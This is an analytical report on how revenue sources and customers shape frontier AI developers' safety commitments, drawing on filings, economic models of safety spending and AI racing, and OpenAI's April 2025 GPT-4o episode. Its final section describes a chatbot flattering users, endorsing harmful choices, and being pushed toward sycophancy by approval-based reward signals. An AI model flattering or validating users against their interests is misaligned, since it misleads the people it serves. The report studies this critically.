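# How business models and customer choices shape frontier AI developers' safety commitments

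## How AI developers earn money and what they promise about safety

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI) and xAI (Grok). They serve very different users, including teenagers who pay nothing, office workers, software firms and armies. All five have made safety commitments, which are public promises to limit, test, withhold or monitor a model or product to prevent harm.

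A company's choice of customers affects how hard its safety promises are to keep. A developer that sells adverts has much more reason to keep people chatting than one that sells coding tools to banks. A strict rule about teenagers is a much heavier burden for a company with millions of teenage users than for one with none. How much the choice of customers explains is harder to say, because founders' beliefs, laws, employees and the limits of the technology also influence what a company does.

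### Six sources of revenue

Most developers have several sources of revenue. The simplest is the subscription, a monthly fee for a better version of a chatbot. Organisations buy in two main ways. Enterprise customers sign contracts for AI that their staff will use or that will go into their own products. Other companies use the API, a programming interface, to build a developer's model into what they sell, and pay by the amount of text processed. API customers that deal with the end users themselves are called downstream firms.

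| Source of revenue | Who pays | Who uses the product | Who may come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | The user, or a parent | The user | The user and people close to them |
| Advertising | Advertisers | Mostly people who pay nothing | Users, through manipulation, overuse or loss of privacy |
| API fees | Downstream firms | Those firms' customers, who may not know whose model they are using | End users the developer never meets, and victims of fraud or hacking |
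| Enterprise contracts | Companies and other organisations | Employees | The organisation itself, its clients and its job applicants |
| Government contracts | Taxpayers, through an agency | Officials and soldiers | People under surveillance or attack |
| AI that supports a social network or search engine | Mainly advertisers on the older business | Anyone on the service, often including teenagers | Users, and publishers who lose readers |

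Subscribers and enterprise customers bear much of the damage when a product fails them, and they can switch to a competitor. Users of an ad-funded service can also leave, but advertisers are the ones who pay. People subjected to a military or police system usually have no dealings with its developer. Economists call harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality, because the price does not reflect it, and they have built formal models of how it affects safety spending. The most serious harms that developers discuss, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, are externalities under all of these business models.

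AI that supports an older business is the hardest of the six to trace in company accounts. Meta, for example, does not have to charge for its assistant, which can cover its costs by keeping people on Instagram or WhatsApp for longer or by helping Meta choose which adverts to show them. That income then appears in Meta's accounts as advertising.

### Revenue and users

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of any company whose main business is AI models. On 26 October 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The filing showed revenue of $16.29 billion for the six months to 30 June 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). An amended filing added third-quarter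 results, with revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to short-term purchases of computing power.

Most of this money appears to come from businesses. More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to 30 September 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the number a year earlier at 950 and calls these customers enterprises, though Anthropic's own category also includes "prosumers", individuals who use its tools heavily. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated the enterprise share of revenue at 80% in June 2026. Programmers seem to matter most. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) cites the filing as showing that business users of Claude who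 do not write code spend under $75 a month on average. Anthropic does not mention advertising in the filing.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come from executives, leaks and the press. Its president, Greg Brockman, put third-quarter revenue for 2026 at about $10 billion, according to a trade-press report, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). Brockman also said on 4 November that most of the company's revenue now comes from enterprise sales, a recent change for a company that built its business on consumer subscriptions (Reuters, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备*, 2026). In February 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and some 50 million paying subscribers. Users who don't subscribe bring in revenue only if advertisers pay to reach them. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07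 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to a leaked audited statement cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue totals are not directly comparable. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that this difference explained why investors had seen an annualised figure of $70 billion for OpenAI when the company's own accounting gave $50 billion. Annualised figures project a shorter period's sales over a full year, so for a company growing this fast they can be much higher than what it has actually earned.

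Google and Meta depend far less on selling AI directly. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, nearly three-quarters of it from advertising. It said in February 2026 that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. Meta reported about $201 billion for 2025, some 98% of it from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. xAI owns the social network X and has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. In January 2026 it claimed about 600 million monthly users across X and Grok together, but this combined figure is little help in estimating Grok's own use. Bloomberg reported that xAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 was $107 million, a figure that is now old.

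### Three kinds of commitment

Developers make commitments in product promises, usage rules and safety frameworks, and they can keep, quietly weaken, openly revise or break each one. A developer keeps a commitment when it does what the wording requires even though doing something else would be more profitable. If it has never faced that choice, its clean record is not very informative. A developer quietly weakens a commitment by letting its practice slacken while the wording stays the same, or by changing the wording without announcing it. It openly revises a commitment by publishing the new text and acknowledging the change. It breaks a commitment by acting against wording that is still in force.

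**Product promises** concern how a particular product will treat its users. A company might promise, for example, that under-18s will get a restricted version or that adverts will not alter a chatbot's answers. It can quietly weaken such a promise by changing a setting. Age-prediction software, for instance, estimates from an account's behaviour whether its user is under 18, and the company chooses how likely this must be before the software restricts the account. If the company raises that threshold, fewer adults complain and more teenagers get the unrestricted version, but the wording of the promise stays the same. Outsiders have more power over product promises than over usage rules or safety frameworks. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against deceptive statements to consumers, injured users can sue, and journalists can open an account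 and test the product.

**Usage rules** list what customers may not do with a model, such as writing malware or running certain kinds of surveillance. The developer enforces them by refusing requests, suspending accounts or ending contracts. This promise is awkward because the company is telling the public that it will restrain its own paying customers, and the public is not a party to the contract and can rarely sue over it. A developer can weaken a rule by privately exempting one large customer or by making little effort to find violations, and outsiders would have difficulty detecting either.

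**Safety frameworks** deal with catastrophic risk. They set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework; both companies have openly revised theirs while competing with each other. When a framework is weakened quietly, it is usually through staff judgements about whether a test result crosses a threshold, how long testing should last and whether a safeguard is good enough. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its safety tests. Outsiders can use it to check some of this reasoning, but the developer decides what goes into it.

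For years, nobody outside the companies could enforce a safety framework. In September 2025, California partly changed that with a law that requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, though a public finding of violation could cost a company more than the fine. Developers can still rewrite their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification.

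Anthropic has some enforcement mechanisms of its own. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Under Delaware law, stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over that duty, but the other people affected cannot. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board, while a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, according to the cover pages of Anthropic's filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who follows the company closely and often criticizes it, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate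 governance than for AI safety.

A prospectus also contains long lists of risks. Anthropic, for example, warned investors that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Such a warning helps protect the company from shareholder lawsuits if the models do behave that way, but it does not commit anyone to preventing it.

### How a choice of customer can affect a commitment

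Keeping a promise may reduce a company's revenue, by an amount that depends on its customers. Forgoing adverts costs a company little if businesses provide nearly all its revenue, but a lot if hundreds of millions of people use its product for free. Large fixed costs make the lost revenue harder to absorb, though they don't change its amount. According to Rijo's account of the amended filing, Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power. Tully calculated from the original filing that about 70% of the $630 billion in its main contracts was non-cancellable.

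Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus fits this pattern. He takes it to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow the development of stronger models only if the whole industry does. On this reading, only the more expensive promise is conditional. There is also a respectable safety argument for that condition, since a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival.

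A developer's legal exposure depends partly on who its customers are. Business customers can negotiate, and their contracts often cap what the developer owes if something goes wrong. But courts are wary of holding minors to contracts, and special privacy rules protect younger children. A developer that sells only to downstream firms may escape some of these duties, or may pass them on to a smaller company that is less able to meet them.

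**What buyers demand.** Large organisations ask for accuracy, confidentiality and predictable behaviour, and some of the work that makes a model reliable also makes it safer. Anthropic told investors that businesses choose Claude because the company builds it to follow written rules about safety and honesty. It made this claim in a document meant to sell shares, so buyers' own accounts would be a useful check. Buyers' demands can also conflict with safety. A military customer may want fewer restrictions, and a lonely user may want a chatbot that always agrees. Even a careful bank pays to protect itself, and has no special reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

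How much a developer can observe and control depends on how it distributes its model. In its own app, it can look for signs of age or distress over many conversations and act on them. Through an API, it sees the requests but often knows nothing about the person behind them. On a classified government network, it may see almost nothing. Once it has released a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models, it can't monitor their use or withdraw them. Monitoring also requires stored data, which many businesses would rather not leave with a supplier. Mowshowitz lists data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter, so it is at least plausible that such issues reduce sales.

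Selling through downstream firms may reduce a developer's legal exposure, but it may also reduce the developer's ability to notice harm. Serving teenagers directly may increase both legal exposure and the ability to notice harm.

### Rival explanations

Commercial motives can explain almost any decision after the fact, whether a company restricts a product (to protect its reputation) or loosens restrictions (to grow). A commercial explanation therefore has to fit the details better than other explanations do, especially the timing of decisions and comparisons between companies.

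Founders' values are the most obvious alternative explanation for developers' safety commitments. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company with unusual legal protections for its mission, and their voting power lets them resist shareholders who want faster profits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in a video for investors that Anthropic had to address the risks while running "a viable business at the same time", according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which relayed a report by the broadcaster CNBC. Values are hard to separate from business models because founders choose both. People who dislike the attention economy may decide to sell to businesses, and the same choices then serve both their principles and their income, so cases where the two conflict are more informative.

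Law and legal exposure overlap but are not quite the same. If a statute binds every developer regardless of who its customers are, and all of them change course when it takes effect, the choice of customer explains little. When a company acts well before any law requires it to, or changes its product only where a law applies, the timing and location of the change help show which pressure caused it.

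Staff pressure matters because a few thousand researchers are hard to replace and can find another job within days. Some of them joined a particular company because of its safety promises. Evidence of this pressure includes resignations, open letters and leaked internal messages. Evidence from before a company decides to weaken a safety commitment is more useful, because executives have an incentive to say afterwards that they had always intended the change.

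Companies sometimes hold back a product because of technical limits. A company may delay a product for adults because its software cannot reliably tell adults from children, or withhold a model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone. If it publicly cites safety as the reason, the explanation would be partly true and would also make the company look good. Technical limits are unlikely to be the whole reason if a rival with similar technology released a similar product in the same month.

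## What economic models predict about spending on safety

Most economic models of safety spending assume that companies care only about profit. This assumption is too simple for AI developers, but it gives a useful baseline. If a developer spends more on safety than profit would justify, something else, such as its founders' values or staff pressure, probably explains the difference.

In models of everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice, the market rewards a fair amount of safety. The results are much less encouraging in models of a race to build more powerful AI, where a catastrophe would ruin every competitor.

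### A provider and its business customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot saves them money, but it sometimes gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses customers or pays a fine. The provider and the agencies can both make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety training.

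The model has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much additional safety training to pay for.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

All participants consider later stages when they make decisions. The provider, for instance, invests in safety in stage 1 because it expects a safer model to bring in higher fees in stage 2.

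Safety enters through a firm's cost of producing one unit:

c = a + b / (n_eff)^β

Here a is the cost that remains even with perfect safety training, and b is the extra cost of accidents when the model has only its basic safety training. n_eff is the amount of useful safety data, and β measures how quickly the extra cost falls as n_eff grows. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the extra cost. If β is 0.5, halving it takes four times as much data. Tsoy took this shape from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

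The useful data comes from two places:

n_eff = k + (n + 1)^ρ

The firm collects k data points and the provider collects n. The 1 stands for the safety the model has before any extra training. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because a provider's general data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 9,999 data points from the provider are worth as much to the agency as 100 of its own. But the provider's data helps every firm, unlike an agency's data, which helps only that agency.

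### A worked example

What a firm earns also depends on its rivals' costs. Tsoy used the Cournot model, a standard account of competition in which firms choose how much to produce and prices adjust until everything sells. The size of the market is M, and γ measures how similar the firms' products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With two firms, the first one's output for each unit of market size is

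q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ))

and its profit is M × q₁². The table applies this formula with γ at 0.5, fixed access fees and no cost for running the model. Profits are before the cost of safety training.

| Situation | Firm 1's cost | Firm 2's cost | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0576M | 0.0576M | 0.1152M |
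| Firm 1 trains | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0860M | 0.0514M | 0.1374M |
| Both costs fall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0784M | 0.0784M | 0.1568M |

When firm 1 trains alone, it gains 0.0284M and firm 2 loses 0.0062M, so the industry gains only 0.0222M. If training costs 0.025M, firm 1 will still pay for it, although the two firms together lose money. Firm 2 has the same incentive, whatever firm 1 does. So both train, and each ends up with 0.0534M after paying for training, less than the 0.0576M it started with.

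This is why Tsoy concludes that downstream firms generally spend more on safety than is good for the industry's profits. Customers benefit, since the price in this example falls from 0.64 to 0.58 when both firms train. When Tsoy counts customers' gains as well as profits, two competing firms never spend too much. With products this similar, overspending would require at least eight firms.

The provider has a different problem, because it has to pay for training before it can bargain for the higher fees that would make the training worthwhile. Suppose it does the training itself, at a cost of 0.03M, and cuts both firms' costs to 0.3. The firms gain 0.0416M between them, so the industry is 0.0116M better off. But if the provider expects to collect only half of the firms' gain, 0.0208M, it will turn the training down. The firms would be willing to pay the provider to go ahead, but each bargains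 alone, so this doesn't happen. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

### When the provider spends too little

In the full model, each firm has a target for its total amount of useful safety data:

target = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

A is how sensitive the firm's profit is to its costs, and λ is the price of one data point. The firm tops up what the provider supplies until it reaches its target. If the provider does more, the firm does less by the same amount, and the product is no safer. The provider still has a reason to invest, because its investment saves the firm money and it can charge for that. Total safety rises only when the provider goes beyond the firm's target, and the firm then stops training altogether.

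As long as the firms still do some of the training themselves, the provider always invests less than would be best for the industry. Once the provider does all the training, the result depends on its bargaining power, which runs from 0 to 1. By Tsoy's formulas, a provider that charges a flat fee in the two-firm example spends too little for the industry if its bargaining power is below 0.75. A provider with very high bargaining power can spend too much, because each firm will pay extra to avoid falling behind a rival that has the model. If customers' gains count too, the provider in this example always spends too little.

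The provider invests more when it has more customers, because one improvement helps all of them. It also invests more when it charges a flat fee instead of charging by the amount of text processed, which is how developers usually price API access. Charging by use raises a firm's cost of each sale, so the firm sells less and the provider collects less of the gain. In the two-firm example, charging by use reduces the provider's reward for investing by only about 6%, so the difference is unlikely to matter much in practice.

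Competition gives the firms a reason to outdo each other on safety, but it also lowers the profits that pay for safety. With two firms, the safety target falls as their products become more similar, until γ, the measure of similarity, reaches about 0.67, and then rises. So the model does not support a general claim that more competition makes AI products safer.

### What the model leaves out

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only common errors that more data can reduce. Buyers have their own reasons to pay for fewer such errors, so the results don't apply to dangers such as help with building weapons.

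The basic model also assumes that the provider faces no legal liability for accidents and no damage to its reputation. These assumptions are questionable for companies as well known as OpenAI, and an appendix relaxes the one about liability. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and safety spending stays the same. If the regulator creates new liability, spending usually rises where training can prevent most of the accidents. Where it can't, spending may fall, because the new costs reduce the profits that reward safety work. These results assume that the provider and each firm can bargain over the firm's safety training as well as the fee, which may be realistic for a bank but hardly for a small firm that signs up online.

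Buyers in the model also know how safe the product is. A real buyer may have only a system card and a salesperson's claims. If buyers can't tell a safer product from a less safe one, the provider can't charge more for it and loses most of its reason to invest in safety.

The model also has only one provider. Tsoy argues that adding rivals would lower access fees without changing safety spending if switching providers is difficult. That argument leaves out any rush to release a stronger model first. When a developer runs its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it is both the provider and the downstream firm. It has no separate firm to leave accidents to, so Tsoy's results for downstream firms are probably the better guide. But many users of such apps pay nothing, and the model doesn't include free users.

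### Harm to outsiders

The firms in Tsoy's model consider an accident only if it harms them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries. They argue that companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread across many people, appears late or is hard to trace. One of their examples is AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The victims may never have used the product, so the company cannot lose them as customers.

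Tsoy's formula gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If β is 1 and a firm pays for only a quarter of the harm its accidents cause, it will aim for half as much safety data as it would if it paid for all the harm. The gap could be far larger for a catastrophe, since a company can't lose more than it owns.

Liability could make companies pay for more of the harm, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing law can do this. Victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and several companies may share responsibility for one product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes that governments require frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophes. Insurers would then have money at stake and could insist on minimum precautions. The proposal depends on whether insurers can judge risks that developers find hard to measure.

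### Minimum safety rules

In Tsoy's model, a government-set minimum level of safety never makes products less safe, assuming perfect enforcement. If the minimum for finished products is below what the firms would reach anyway, nothing changes. If it is higher, the firms meet it and the provider invests at least as much as before. A minimum for the provider's model may achieve nothing, because the firms can cut back their own training in response. Very strict rules reduce profits, so firms may give up on AI or the provider may leave the market.

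Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reached a more worrying result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose technology and a specialist adapts it. The two agree on how to split the revenue before either invests, and safer products bring in more revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much.

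In the simplest numerical example, with an equal split and no regulation, each company adds 0.25, bringing the product's safety level to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or give up the product. The specialist still makes a profit of 0.0049, so it carries on, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245.

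The drop is small, but in this example any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would lower it to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with one specialist and costs of this kind, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire for any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

Safety rules that apply to both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. A simple promise would not achieve this, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

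Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost function and their treatment of competition and bargaining. The main reason seems to be how the specialist responds when the developer does less on safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety regardless, so a developer that does less ends up with a worse product and less revenue. A weak rule protects the developer from that loss by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, firms already do this without a rule, so a weak rule changes nothing.

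The timing of the bargain also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer has already secured its share of the revenue when it shifts work to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing, and a firm with more safety work left to do will pay less. A long revenue-sharing deal is closer to the first case, and a contract renegotiated for each new AI model is closer to the second.

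### Racing against other developers

Developers also race each other to build stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers that each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. They go faster than they would if they decided together, because the first to arrive is likely to win more of the market, and because each counts only its own losses even though a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all three.

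In Gan's main scenario, the race lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes into capability research would extend the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Requiring every developer to spend at least 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, without limiting its speed would cut the risk only to about 54%. One developer slowing down alone would also help much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

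These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce a race at that speed. In Gan's model, the share of the extra risk that comes from wanting to win also depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe, averaging 65% when the race carries a 75% chance and 44% when it carries a 25% chance. The finding about acting alone is more useful here because it supports the argument that a safety-minded company may reasonably refuse to slow down by itself.

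Even companies that care only about profit can have reason not to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and once AI gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Suppose that racing together makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at half the racing speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research then lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, so both firms are better off slowing down if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above about 5% a year.

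Two firms may fail to cooperate even when both would be better off doing so. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a lead internally before its rival notices. The firms in the model also have to agree roughly on how dangerous the technology is, and real developers may not.

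The outlook is worse with more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Beyond a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can lead firms to release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, but can occasionally lead them to wait so that they can learn from a rival's experience. A delay is therefore weak evidence that a company cares about safety.

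In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. Executives who take legal advice, answer to regulators and have billions of dollars at stake may behave differently.

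### Predictions for real companies

If profit explains most safety spending, developers would protect paying customers better than other people. A company that sells mainly to businesses would spend heavily on accuracy and confidentiality, and less on preventing harm to people who aren't its customers. If a developer gave up large sales to protect those people before it faced any legal pressure to do so, that would be strong evidence against the profit explanation.

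Free users bring in money only indirectly, so companies will probably add most protections for them after lawsuits, bad publicity or complaints from advertisers. If a company restricts a popular feature for teenagers before any of these occur, its values are a more likely explanation than financial pressure.

Promises that slow a developer down should be the hardest to keep, whoever its customers are. Gan's calculation leaves out revenue from customers during the race, so the pressure should be similar for Anthropic and OpenAI. If both weaken such promises at around the same time, or make them conditional on what rivals do, racing explains the change better than their customers do. The experiment suggests that whichever company has fallen behind will make such a change first.

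The timing of a delayed product should also help show why the company waited. A company that is waiting to learn from a rival should launch soon after the rival's version succeeds, and drop its own if the rival runs into trouble. A company with a real safety objection should hold back in both cases.

Chatbot laws such as New York's may eventually help to settle Tsoy's disagreement with Laufer and colleagues. If a law sets a low safety minimum only for downstream firms, and developers respond by doing less safety work, Laufer and colleagues' warning will have been right.

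## OpenAI, user approval and advertising in ChatGPT

Only about one in 20 ChatGPT users pays for it. OpenAI can't use payments to judge how much the rest value it, so it relies on other signs, such as how they rate an answer and whether they come back. Both may reward a chatbot for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when this makes its answers less accurate or goes against their interests.

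OpenAI released a very sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025, almost nine months before it announced any adverts. Advertising is therefore unlikely to have caused the sycophancy, but it could make the underlying problem worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's main model since May 2024, and OpenAI had adjusted its personality several times. After the update of 25 April 2025, users posted screenshots of the model praising absurd business ideas and applauding a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week later, explains in unusual detail how this happened.

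To update a model, OpenAI first fine-tunes it on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI sets the weight of each.

In April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

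OpenAI did not publish the weights, but some invented numbers show how a new signal can tip the balance. Suppose the older signals give a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the older signals share the remaining 1 − w, the total scores are:

candid = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

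Training rewards the candid answer as long as w is below one third. Above that, it rewards flattery, even though the older signals still score the candid answer higher.

This fits OpenAI's explanation that the new training weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and suspected that several changes together caused the problem. It called this an early assessment, so the thumbs data may not be the only cause.

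The warning signs before release were weak. OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compared ratings and usage between a small group given the new version and other users, the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers, the staff who chat with a model before release to judge its behaviour, said the new version felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone than about flattery.

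OpenAI went with the user data over the judgment of its expert testers. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that it should have paid more attention to the testers. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the new version daily. OpenAI did not mention revenue in its account, and a company can sincerely take heavy use as a sign that its product is helpful.

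By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had a commercial reason to act quickly, since the flattery was obvious enough to make the product look ridiculous, and a more subtly flattering model might have stayed in use longer.

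OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before release, to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help when users regret taking bad advice, but not when they remain happy with it.

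There is some evidence that OpenAI followed through. Its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included sycophancy tests. In early measurements of real conversations, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less often than the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but they suggest that a company can substantially reduce flattery for free users.

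### Do people prefer a chatbot that flatters them?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When users described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed them 47% of the time.

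Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, each participant recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot or one that challenged them. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

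| | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | Imagined dispute, varying its supposed author | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

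The last two rows matter most to a company that trains on ratings and watches its usage figures. People thought the flattering replies were better and were about 13% more willing to return with similar questions. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and some called it "objective" or "honest" when it was repeating their own view.

Neither a less human tone nor telling people that the adviser was an AI reduced the effect on their judgement of the dispute. So making ChatGPT sound more neutral, or reminding people that it is a machine, probably wouldn't solve the problem.

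The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore show that people prefer support to criticism, not that they prefer flattery to a careful, balanced answer. Participants also said only that they would return, and nobody checked whether they did. Cheng and colleagues randomly varied the replies people received, not the companies' training methods. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science* responding to the study, therefore goes a little too far in crediting it with establishing a causal link between how companies align their models and how people behave. An independent replication that followed users for several weeks would be more convincing.

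The study also weakens the case that free products are the main cause of sycophancy, because the 11 models included Claude, from Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, and several that anyone can download. Training on human approval is a more likely common cause, since developers with very different customers use it. A mass-market company may still have less reason to correct the problem. Cheng and colleagues think market forces are unlikely to fix it and propose that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release.

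### Emotional reliance and the retirement of GPT-4o

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that month, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI was concerned about attachment that came at the expense of users' relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by about 80%, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

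The same month, according to the New York Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced intense competition and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The usage target and the safety work don't have to conflict, because most people are not emotionally dependent on a chatbot. But someone who relies on ChatGPT every evening counts towards the target and is also one of the people the safety work is meant to protect.

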